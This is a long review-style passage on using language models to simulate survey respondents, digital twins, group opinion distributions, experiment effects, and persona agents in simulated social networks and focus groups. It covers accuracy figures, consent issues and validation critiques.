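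Differences in people's general tendencies made up 6 per cent of the variation around the question averages, stable reactions to particular questions 55 per cent, and noise 39 per cent. The twins recovered about a third of the variation from general tendencies but only a tenth of the variation from stable reactions, of which people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Inconsistency in people's answers therefore explains only part of the twins' failure, because most of the variation they miss is stable.

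Ahn and colleagues repeated the comparison with the average answer on four datasets, including the mega-study and the GPT-3 predictions from *Out of One, Many*. The average answer was more accurate than the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Researchers can compute the average only if they already have real people's answers to the question, in which case they may not need twins. But if a twin is no more accurate than the average, its accuracy doesn't show that it represents a particular person.

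Some of the missing information was in the participants' records. A simple regression on those records, trained on other participants' answers to the same question, explained 15 per cent of the variation in Twin-2K-500 and 9 per cent in the mega-study, while the twins explained 5 and 4 per cent. The regression had an advantage because its training data showed which parts of a record matter for a given question, whereas the language model had to infer this from general knowledge.

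### Which questions improve

The Stanford results look much better than Columbia's. Park and colleagues' twins, built from interviews and survey answers, were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. They agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 64 per cent of the time. In Columbia's mega-study, however, twins with full records gave answers closer to those of the model without any record than to those of the actual people.

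A likely reason for this is that Stanford's material was closer to its test. The GSS asks about politics, religion, family and institutions, which the interviews also covered, and the survey twins saw people's answers to other GSS questions. Columbia's records were largely personality tests, but the new studies asked about topics such as online targeting. The choice of model is an unlikely explanation. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the normalised accuracy of the interview twins only from 85 to 87 per cent, although other details of the method changed too.

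Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within one dataset. The twins' predictions of people's specific reactions explained 13.4 per cent of the variation on ten questions about the participants' own support for policies, but 0.4 per cent on 29 other questions, even though people's reactions to those were nearly as stable. A question's broad subject doesn't reliably indicate how well twins will predict the answers, however, since political outcomes had lower correlations than others in the mega-study. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the record contains something that bears directly on the question.

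If so, retrieving the relevant answers should help, and a Dutch study tested this. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a long-running panel of households. They built twins from people's answers before 2023 and tested them on answers the same people gave later. Some twins had only 34 background facts. Others also had a written profile based on earlier answers, and the most elaborate version added the earlier answers most similar in meaning to each new question. The results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires were:

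| Information in the prompt | Individual answers matched | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Facts and profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Facts, profile and similar earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It fell by 42 per cent from the first row to the last, while the twins matched only about five more individual answers in every hundred. Most of the drop in divergence came from the background facts, which are cheap to collect. The earlier answers may have added so little because they came from one-off surveys on other subjects.

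The distributions were most realistic for family, politics and religion, and least realistic for leisure and personality. The twins also did better on yes-or-no questions and with people whose answers were typical. When Jia and colleagues grouped people by similar answers, the twins' answers produced almost entirely different groups. A market researcher who used the twins to segment customers would therefore get the wrong segments, even if the totals for each question looked acceptable.

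Stanford's richer prompts improved aggregate results as well as individual answers. Compared with demographics alone, interviews and survey answers together halved the average error in the question means and raised the SD ratio from 0.70 to 0.87. But Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that more elaborate persona descriptions made simulated people more alike and often less accurate. For added detail to help, it has to come from the person and be relevant to the task.

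Another approach is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on real people's answers. Park and colleagues raised GSS accuracy to 75.2 per cent by fine-tuning an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. The benefit may not extend to new questions. In a collection of 210 social science experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model explained 7.6 per cent of individual variation in the studies used for its training. In the other studies, it explained 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a model without this training.

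Fine-tuning can also make twins' answers vary more like people's without making each twin a better match for its person. In the mega-study, it raised the typical ratio of the twins' standard deviation to that of the human participants from 0.63 to 0.93, so the twins disagreed with one another about as much as people do. But the share of variation that the twins explained through people's specific reactions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent, and the twins with unusual opinions were not the ones whose human counterparts held them.

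### Consent of the people simulated

Survey participants decide which questions to answer, but a digital twin can generate answers to questions they never saw, including ones they would have refused. A more accurate twin is less likely to attribute opinions to people that they don't hold, but it may reveal something private.

Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They told participants that the project would build models of how they might behave, that other researchers might get access for academic purposes, and that complete anonymity was hard to achieve. Pseudonyms offer limited protection when a transcript contains a whole life story. The researchers also warned that future models might infer more from the same interview, so participants had to consent before anyone knew the full risk.

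Participants can withdraw their data for 25 years after the study. Withdrawal is easy when a twin exists only as a prompt, because deleting the transcript deletes the twin. It is harder after fine-tuning, because reliably removing the influence of the person's answers would mean retraining the model without them.

Commercial interest makes these limits more important. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. Peng and colleagues report that Simile raised $100 million. The data collection predates the company, and Park and colleagues state that Stanford holds the data and that the consent terms permit only academic use.

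Columbia instead lets anyone download Twin-2K-500, and Peng and colleagues count about 15,000 downloads. This access let Ahn and colleagues test how much a regression would extract from the same records that the twins had used. Academics can apply for Stanford's survey responses and the twins' answers, but not for the transcripts they would need to rebuild the interview twins. The drawback of Columbia's approach is that the public records combine income, religion and politics with scores for anxiety and depression. The researchers withhold participants' recruitment IDs, but someone who knows a participant well might still recognise them from such a detailed record. Their ethics board classed the study as exempt because it involved only harmless tasks and questions, a description that covers the two and a half hours participants spent answering but not what the thousands of people who can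 download the data may later ask their twins.

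## Predicting a group's answers as a whole

Digital twins are meant to predict each person's answers accurately, but many users of simulated populations need only group-level figures, such as the share of adults who support a new tax. To estimate these, a researcher can skip simulating individuals and ask the model once what percentage of the population would choose each option.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced a general form of this in 2025, called verbalized sampling. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model writes several possible responses with a probability for each, and software then draws from the list. The method is a remedy for mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same response every time. Zhang and colleagues traced mode collapse to typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar text among the people who rate responses during training.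 Because of this preference, training favours typical answers.

Verbalized sampling works because models are often better at describing a distribution than at reproducing it one answer at a time. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites several studies of this gap, including some on coin flips. A model can state that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but its simulated tosses follow systematic patterns.

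### Forty agents or one request

Özkan compared the two approaches using the character cards made from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In the first approach, 40 characters drawn from this pool each chose one option in a described scenario, in 40 separate calls to a Qwen model. In the second, the same model gave the whole population's distribution in one call, and Özkan averaged three such calls. Four scenarios with five repetitions each gave 20 comparisons:

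| | Independent agents | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the most popular option | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Entropy | 0.77 | 1.46 |

Entropy measures how widely answers spread over the options, where p is an option's share:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is zero when everybody chooses the same option. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same entropy, which is about 2.2 for the agents and 4.3 for the single request. Özkan counted a comparison as collapsed if the share of the agents' most popular option exceeded that of the top option in the direct distribution by more than 0.15. This happened in 85 per cent of the comparisons. A second model, GLM-5.2, showed the same pattern.

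Each agent picks the option that seems to fit its character best, and for most characters that is the same option. In a larger set of 16 scenarios, the agents' answers clustered most when one option was the sensible choice. The agents preserved more of the differences between types of people when the choice depended on budget or values. But their answers also clustered on matters of taste, and in a scenario about food, 96 per cent chose the same option.

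Neither column of the table contains human answers, so the comparison shows that the two approaches disagree but not which is closer to how the Turkish public would answer. If 69 per cent of Turks really would choose the most popular option, the agents would be right, not the single request. The 85 per cent figure has the same limitation, because it measures collapse relative to the direct distribution.

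Özkan did have human answers to the survey's own questions, and compared with those, both approaches seem to get the spread wrong. When three models answered persona by persona, their answers varied far too little, with SD ratios of 0.40 to 0.56. Asking for the distribution directly improved the match by 7 to 10 points out of 100, but the answers then varied too much, with SD ratios of 1.26 to 1.37. Some of the gap in the table is therefore probably due to the direct distribution being too flat.

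The overshoot probably occurs because a model listing percentages gives every option a sizable share, including extremes that few people choose. If humans split 5/20/50/20/5 over five options and the model gives 10/20/40/20/10, only a tenth of the answers are misplaced, but the SD ratio is 1.22.

The simplest correction is to sharpen the distribution by raising each share to a power and rescaling. This also moves the average towards the most popular option. For example, if three options are scored 1, 2 and 3, squaring a 50/30/20 split gives about 66/24/11 and lowers the mean from 1.7 to 1.45. In Özkan's test, sharpening lowered accuracy by four points. A correction that narrowed the distribution while keeping its mean fixed brought the SD ratio down to 1.11 and improved accuracy by two points. Researchers need some real answers to know how much to narrow the distribution. However, the overshoot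 was similar in all three models, so one setting might work for many questions.

### Why temperature does not help

A researcher who wants to keep the individual agents might try to make their answers more varied by raising the temperature. This setting changes each option's probability p before the software draws an answer:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes unlikely options more likely. Özkan tried values from 0.3 to 1.3, and the SD ratio stayed at about 0.5.

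Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. At a temperature of 1.3, the second option's probability rises only to about 3 per cent. Reaching 30 per cent would take a temperature of 5.4, which would also flatten the probabilities for questions whose answers should be nearly certain, such as whether a retired persona has a full-time job.

Özkan argues that the missing variation is between personas, whereas raising the temperature only adds randomness within each call. That should still raise the total variance, however, so the flat result also implies that the probabilities in each call were very lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this, finding the problem in the probabilities themselves and tracing it to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Character-Name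 Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar result by Liu. After preference training, all of a model's repeated answers had the same meaning on 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness.

Adding backstories to Özkan's personas lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points and reduced the SD ratio to between 0.20 and 0.37.

### Giving the answers back to characters

A single distribution can't show which individuals hold which opinion. Özkan reintroduces individual characters by multiplying each option's share in the direct distribution by the character's propensity to choose it, given their profile.

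Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of travellers would book a cheap flight and 40 per cent a comfortable one. Half of the characters have low incomes and a propensity of 2 to 1 for the cheap flight. The other half have high incomes and the opposite propensity. Each group's propensities are multiplied by the model's percentages, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. As a result, 25 per cent of the low-income characters and 57 per cent of the high-income ones book the comfortable flight. Across both groups, the share is 41 per cent, close to the model's 40 per cent.

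This requires one model call per scenario, however many characters there are, so it costs much less than running separate agents. But the gap between rich and poor comes entirely from the propensities. A single call can't supply these for each character, so they have to come from a rule applied to the profiles. A researcher therefore can't present the gap as a finding of the simulation. The same is true of the joint distribution of answers, which separate requests don't supply.

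### Simulation or recall

A model that gives a country's opinions in one step may be repeating published survey results. Özkan tested for this by changing the prompt in ways that should affect the answers and in ways that should not. A relevant change moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change, the placebo, moved it by 1.49 points, so the first shift is weak evidence of reasoning. The test was small, and the model passed one of the three checks on relevant changes and neither of the two on irrelevant ones.

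The predictions for subgroups were also less accurate than repeating the national figures. They got the direction of the differences between subgroups right 62 per cent of the time.

Özkan then had the models predict a past Turkish election from respondents' values, leaving out their party preferences. The direct distribution was 0.05 from the official result in total variation distance, closer than the respondents' own reported votes, at 0.10. The model is very unlikely to have worked out the result from people's values more accurately than those people reported it, so Özkan classes the prediction as recall.

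The individual agents failed in the opposite way, giving the largest party 88 per cent of the vote when it had won 42.6 per cent. Supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had nearly the same values in the survey, so the cards lacked what separated them, such as identity and feelings about the candidates.

Özkan also built cards from five of each respondent's values and used them to predict ten other attitudes. The predictions were about three points more accurate than those from demographics alone. Recall of the national results is a weaker explanation here, because it should help both kinds of card equally. The gain probably comes from associations the models learned between attitudes. Özkan acknowledges that a real test would need answers collected after the models' training.

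### How well the direct method matches real people

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested direct prediction on a much wider range of human data. (This is a different group from the one that selected personas by optimal transport.) They combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, covering political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual puzzles. The model receives a description of the participants and a multiple-choice question, and predicts how the group's answers split. The score compares the model's prediction Q and a uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share, with the human distribution P:

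S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) ÷ TV(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the uniform distribution scores 0. If humans split 60/30/10, the uniform distribution has a total variation distance of 0.27 from their answers, so a model's prediction must be within 0.16 to score at least 40. In practice, the researchers divide by the uniform distribution's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on a question where human answers split evenly.

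The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Larger models did better, and among eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, which gives some reason to expect newer models to score higher. More reasoning before answering didn't help, and it lowered Claude's score slightly, to 39.5.

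Models predicted stated opinions best and did worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Özkan found a similar gap when a model booked flights from Istanbul to Berlin for survey-based personas. About 80 per cent took the cheapest flight. Comfort mattered more to the richer personas, but only 32 per cent of those with high incomes chose comfort. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than a uniform distribution on manipulative personality traits, belief in conspiracies and how funny jokes are.

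Predictions also got worse when the prompt named a specific group, by an average of about 1 point for groups defined by gender and 10 points for those defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

They also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores on the most divisive questions. In an analysis of the causes, they split the overall effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following the instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied predictions.

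Some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the answers, because they read the untuned models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The net effect of tuning was still positive, so a researcher who can't train their own model is usually better off with a large tuned one.

### Training a model on survey results

Researchers can also train a model to predict distributions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, which makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question. The training minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over all the pairs:

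Loss = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of real people in the group who chose an option, and q is the model's probability for it. If people split 60/40, the loss is zero when the model gives the same split, 0.31 when it gives 90/10 and 1.18 when it gives 99/1. The loss rises steeply as the model's probability for a real minority's answer approaches zero, so the model learns to give some probability to every answer that people actually give. Hu and colleagues point out that preference training minimises a divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which allows a model to put nearly all its probability on one well-rewarded answer.

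Suh and colleagues tested their models on Pew questions about topics that were not in the training data, and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives Wasserstein distances for Llama 3 70B:

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
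| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the distance that sampling error alone would leave. Training closed 41 per cent of the gap between the best prompt and this floor on the Pew topics, and half of the gap on the General Social Survey. Even Llama 2 7B, an older model with a tenth as many parameters, reached 0.106 on the Pew topics after training, a smaller distance than the large model achieved with any prompt.

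The improvement carried over to groups missing from the training data. Training a Llama 2 model closed 45 per cent of the gap for age groups, none of which were in the training data, and 47 per cent for the groups it had seen. The model could have improved just by moving closer to the national average, so Suh and colleagues checked whether its answers depended on the group in the prompt. Real people's opinions differ more the further apart their levels of education are. The trained model reproduced this pattern, including for four levels it had not seen, but the untrained model did not.

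Training on a quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their smaller models to 0.07, still more than twice the floor. It is still unclear whether training works for combinations of traits, such as young rural women, or keeps up with changes in opinion.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines whether low diversity is a permanent feature of language models or an estimation error that more data would remove. It measures diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a multiple-choice question this is the sum of the squared shares, so humans who split 30/40/30 have a collision probability of 0.34 and a simulation that splits 10/80/10 has one of 0.66. If training on limited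 data gives shares q with average error b, the expected gap is:

E[Σ q²] − Σ p² = Σ Var(q) + Σ b² + 2 Σ pb

The first two terms can't be negative, so even a model whose errors average to zero will give answers that are too concentrated, because its estimates are noisy. The third term can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the answers vary too much instead. All three terms shrink towards zero as the model learns the target distribution more accurately.

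Training on individual answers can also improve the predicted distribution. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions were 36 per cent closer to the human distributions than before training, although another version of the paper gives 26 per cent. The gain is only in the distribution, since Ahn and colleagues found no improvement in predicting individuals in new studies.

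### Predicting the effects of experiments

The best evidence for simulation concerns differences between groups rather than the answers themselves. In a survey experiment, some participants see a message, others don't, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. For a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people with various demographic profiles would respond in each condition, then calculated the differences between the average answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

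Leakage doesn't explain this result. In the version later published in *Nature*, the correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

Effects are easier to predict than opinion levels because any error that affects both conditions equally cancels out. If a message raises support for a policy from 40 to 44 per cent and a simulation predicts a rise from 60 to 68, both levels are wrong by at least 20 points, but the direction of the effect is right. The predicted effect is twice as large as the real one. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects in the study were also about twice as large as the real ones. If the factor were the same for every effect, halving the predictions would correct them.

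The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments against each other, but were still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A health agency choosing among 20 vaccination messages faces this harder task. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants.

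Simulations do much worse at showing whether an effect exists. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But 68 to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant among humans were significant in the simulations, depending on the model.

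Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas, half of which have a real effect. At these rates, the simulation would find significant effects for about 40 of the 50 real ones and for 34 to 42 of the other 50, so only about half of its significant results would be correct. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because some of the original experiments were probably too small to detect real effects.

Exaggerated effects and under-dispersion both contribute to this problem. A significance test divides the effect by its standard error, and the result usually counts as significant if the ratio is above 1.96. With two groups of 200 people, an effect of 1 point on a 100-point scale, and answers with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, far from significant. If the simulation doubles the effect and halves the standard deviation, the ratio becomes 2 and the effect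 counts as significant. Simulating 2,000 agents per group would raise the ratio to 6.3 without adding any information about real people.

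## Persona agents in simulated social networks and focus groups

Agents in a simulated survey answer separately, but people in social networks and focus groups react to what others have just posted or said. To simulate this, researchers include some agents' output in other agents' prompts. Personas that match a real population and answer surveys well may still not behave like a real crowd when they interact.

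Social scientists have simulated crowds since the 1970s with agent-based models, in which each agent follows a few simple rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the groups gradually separate. Since "Generative Agents" introduced a simulated small town in 2023, many researchers have replaced the rules with language models.

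### A social network of 500 personas

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform to test proposals for making political debate online less divisive. Each of its 500 users is a persona with the demographics, party, ideology and interests of a respondent to the American National Election Studies. A language model adds an occupation and hobbies and writes a public biography. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then makes the users' decisions over 10,000 steps:

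1. The software selects a user at random and supplies ten news headlines and a timeline of ten posts.
2. Five of the posts come from accounts the user follows. The other five come from strangers, and popular posts are more likely to appear.
3. The model, acting as the user, writes a post about a headline or reposts something from the timeline.
4. The user may also follow another account, after seeing its biography and follower count.

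The users mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index, where E is the number of links between parties and I the number within them:

E–I index = (E − I) ÷ (E + I)

The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8 per cent of links crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. In one run, the correlation was 0.01.

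The researchers then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a company would be likely to adopt. The numbers are averages over five runs:

| Version of the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Reposts of the most popular post | Party separation and extreme users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 203 | 243 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | 57 | Extreme users gain influence |
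| Less-reposted posts first | 132 | 121 | No measurable change |
| More posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Posts with empathy and reasoning first | 168 | 180 | Both problems shrink |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | Little change |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Favouring empathy and reasoning moved the E–I index to −0.74, meaning about 13 per cent of links crossed party lines. One of the unmodified runs also ended at −0.74, so comparing single runs could have hidden the improvement. The change also made attention slightly more unequal overall, even though the most popular user had fewer followers.

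Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may be inherent in networks that grow through emotional sharing, because the problems appeared without a recommendation algorithm. But half of the unmodified timeline consists of posts recommended for their popularity. Switching to chronological order reduced the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 means everyone has equally many, and close to 1 means one user has nearly all). Much of the inequality in this simulation therefore came from the recommendations. The conclusion fits party separation better, since the chronological feed did not reduce that separation.

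Real users may not separate as sharply. The election survey records respondents' politics but not whom they would follow online, so the personas' match with real voters doesn't show that they choose whom to follow as real users would. Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, and these agents may do the same. If they do, showing people more posts from opponents could fail in the simulation but work on a real platform.

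### Why a plausible crowd is weak evidence

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact and represent people. Twenty-two of the studies relied mainly on subjective validation, including 15 that relied on it entirely. Typically, the researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged the behaviour believable, or the researchers noted that it resembled a known pattern such as an echo chamber. Most studies ran their simulation only once, and none carried out the tests needed to show how much the results depended on its settings.

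Believability is an easy test to pass, because developers train language models to write convincing text. The training data also contain extensive descriptions of echo chambers, so agents may imitate those descriptions instead of forming echo chambers through their interactions.

A comparison with real data can still test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg call a simulation operationally valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Many simulations of social media are meant to test feed algorithms, but their creators check whether the posts are worded like real ones. An algorithm's effect depends on which posts people react to and how those reactions spread. Larooij and Törnberg tested their own platform more thoroughly than most of the studies they reviewed, running it five times and checking that two other language models produced similar patterns. But its main validation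 is still that it resembles known patterns, which their review classes as subjective.

Interaction can turn a small individual error into a large collective one. Suppose that each share of a post reaches 10 new people, and that 8 per cent of them share it again. Each share then leads to R = 0.8 further shares on average. Counting the original post, the average size of the whole cascade is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

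This gives 5 shares. If agents share 9 per cent of the time instead of 8, R is 0.9 and the cascade doubles to 10 shares. In a survey about sharing, the same error would change the result by one percentage point.

Errors can also cancel, which makes them hard to find. In the next example, the agents share too readily but have slightly too few followers. The platform then changes its feed so that every share reaches two more people:

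| | Real users | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| New people reached by each share | 10 | 8.89 |
| Chance that each of them shares | 8% | 9% |
| Average cascade before the change | 5 | 5 |
| Average cascade after the change | 25 | 50 |

A researcher who compared only the cascades before the change would find a perfect match, but the simulation's prediction for the new feed is twice the true figure.

Different rules can also produce the same pattern. Followers may concentrate on a few accounts because the feed promotes popular posts, in which case a chronological feed would help. But if users instead treat a high follower count as a recommendation, hiding the counts would be the better remedy. Hiding them did little in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, but this only shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to follower counts. Similarly, Schelling's model shows that a preference for similar neighbours can divide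 a city, but critics pointed out that discriminatory lending can too.

Like the agents in Verasight's simulated polls, agents in a simulated network share the tendencies of the model they run on. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that shows how this affects interaction. Two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one point less than the opponent also gets a 20-point bonus. Language models nearly always request 19 or 20, while the median human request is 17. The highest-scoring request against these agents is therefore 18 or 19, which would miss the bonus at least half of the time against people.

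### Larger societies and comparisons with real users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. A recommendation system selects posts for each agent, and a clock activates agents according to how likely they are to be online at that hour. The agents can take 21 kinds of action, such as commenting, following and muting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some actions don't call the language model, in order to save computing power.

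OASIS simulated 198 real cases of rumours spreading on Twitter. The agents were given the profiles, follower links and earlier posts of the 100 to 700 users involved in each case, and each rumour's simulated spread was compared with its real path. OASIS also repeated an experiment on herding, which tests whether an early like or dislike on a comment influences later votes. The agents followed the crowd more strongly than people do. That difference matters for any study of popularity, because each agent's vote becomes a cue for the next agent.

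These comparisons involve far fewer users than the million-agent simulations. Yang and colleagues create the largest populations by drawing traits such as age, personality and profession independently, which can produce implausible combinations such as a 19-year-old surgeon. A million agents can therefore represent a population less accurately than a few hundred based on real accounts.

Piao, Yan and colleagues' *AgentSociety* (2025) simulates more of society, with more than 10,000 agents that have emotions, needs, jobs and daily journeys through a city. The researchers used it to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability, and report that the outcomes agree with real-world experiments. Agreement on five subjects is better evidence than agreement on one, but a simulator with so many parts can reach the right outcome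 for the wrong reason in many ways.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made a more direct comparison between the effect of a change on agents and its effect on people. They used OASIS to run 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents, each with an age, gender and level of education. Over 20 steps, the agents read feeds of 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. Some feeds contained two or four extra posts from reliable news outlets. The researchers compared the results with an experiment in which real YouTube users received more news recommendations. Because the amounts of extra news differed, they divided the increase in news's share of users' activity by the increase in its share of the feed:

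| | Increase in news shown (points) | Increase in news's share of activity (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 12.0 | 16.3 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two extra posts | 4.9 | 6.6 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four extra posts | 9.9 | 11.0 | 1.11 |

Li and colleagues consider these ratios closely aligned, but the comparison lacks a baseline. Agents that chose posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news's share of their activity would rise as much as its share of the feed. Against that baseline, the agents with two extra posts did well. But the agents with four extra posts, whose feeds changed nearly as much as the YouTube users' did, were closer to random choice than to the human result. The YouTube experiment also measured a different activity, videos watched.

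Moving two news posts to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, producing about seven times as many reactions to news as placing two posts at random. However, 70 per cent of reactions in the unmodified feeds went to the first three of the 40 posts, and the top post received the same number whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one text and can favour its beginning for unrelated reasons. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

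Their simulation also left out most of the interaction that makes a network hard to predict. The feeds did not adapt to what agents liked, so a popular post could not gain a larger audience. The comparison supports using agents to predict immediate reactions to a changed feed, but it provides little evidence about how a platform develops over months.

### Simulated focus groups

In a focus group, a moderator typically leads six to ten people in a discussion. Political parties use these groups to hear how voters justify their views, adopt each other's language and change their minds. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when a party may use simulated groups instead. The rules depend on the purpose of the group, the cost of a mistake and how closely the simulation is based on real people:

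| Purpose | Consequence of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how views form in discussion | Any | A human group, with AI only as an assistant |
| Testing messages | Internal learning only | Simple personas are acceptable |
| Testing messages | Limited, reversible decisions | Personas based on real data, preferably checked with people |
| Testing messages | Advertising, targeting or other high-stakes use | A simulation checked with people, then live groups or experiments before use |

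Simulated groups can't replace human ones for the first purpose because the agents tend to agree too readily, drift from their personas and leave out minority views. Novelli and colleagues cite a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents from opposing political camps moved towards the model's default norms as they debated. In simulated focus groups by Zhang and colleagues, the agents often repeated opinions and soon stopped producing new ideas. A political party could mistake such a conversation for a consensus among voters.

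Testing messages is easier because the party only needs to compare options. But agents can overreact to text they have just read. In *Marginal Moments*, an exercise the polling company Ipsos ran during a general election campaign, four of five AI personas switched to a different party's candidate after reading statements from the local candidates. Five personas provide only weak evidence about voters, and Ipsos itself recommends AI personas mainly for early creative work.

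Novelli and colleagues illustrate their rules with an invented campaign that has three messages. The simulation ranks message A first, B second and C last, so the party drops C. Live groups then prefer B and raise doubts about A that the simulation had missed. The example shows why live groups are necessary, but it also exposes a weakness in the rules. If real voters would have liked C best, the party never finds out, because no voter sees it. The rules treat early filtering as low risk, although wrongly rejecting a message can do as much harm as wrongly choosing one. A party could reduce this risk by occasionally including a rejected message in the live groups.

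Some of the risks come from how parties would use the method. Simulations cost so little that a faction could repeat one until it gets the result it wants. Novelli and colleagues also expect staff to lose the skill of interpreting real conversations if they rarely hear any. They would prohibit some uses no matter how accurate the simulation is, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, discouraging particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation.

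### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues defend simulation as a research method while accepting many of these criticisms. They identify five problems: too little diversity, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, excessive agreeableness, humanlike results produced by non-human processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have used only a few of the available techniques. For example, a model may be less agreeable when asked to act as an expert predicting people's behaviour than when asked to play a person.

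Language models have quickly become better at predicting the results of survey experiments. In Hewitt and colleagues' collection of these experiments, predictions from two versions of GPT-3 had correlations of −0.09 and 0.25 with the real effects, after adjustment for measurement error. GPT-3.5 reached 0.82 and GPT-4 reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. This is strong evidence that newer models predict individual reactions better, but weaker evidence about networks and focus groups, because the simulated participants did not interact.

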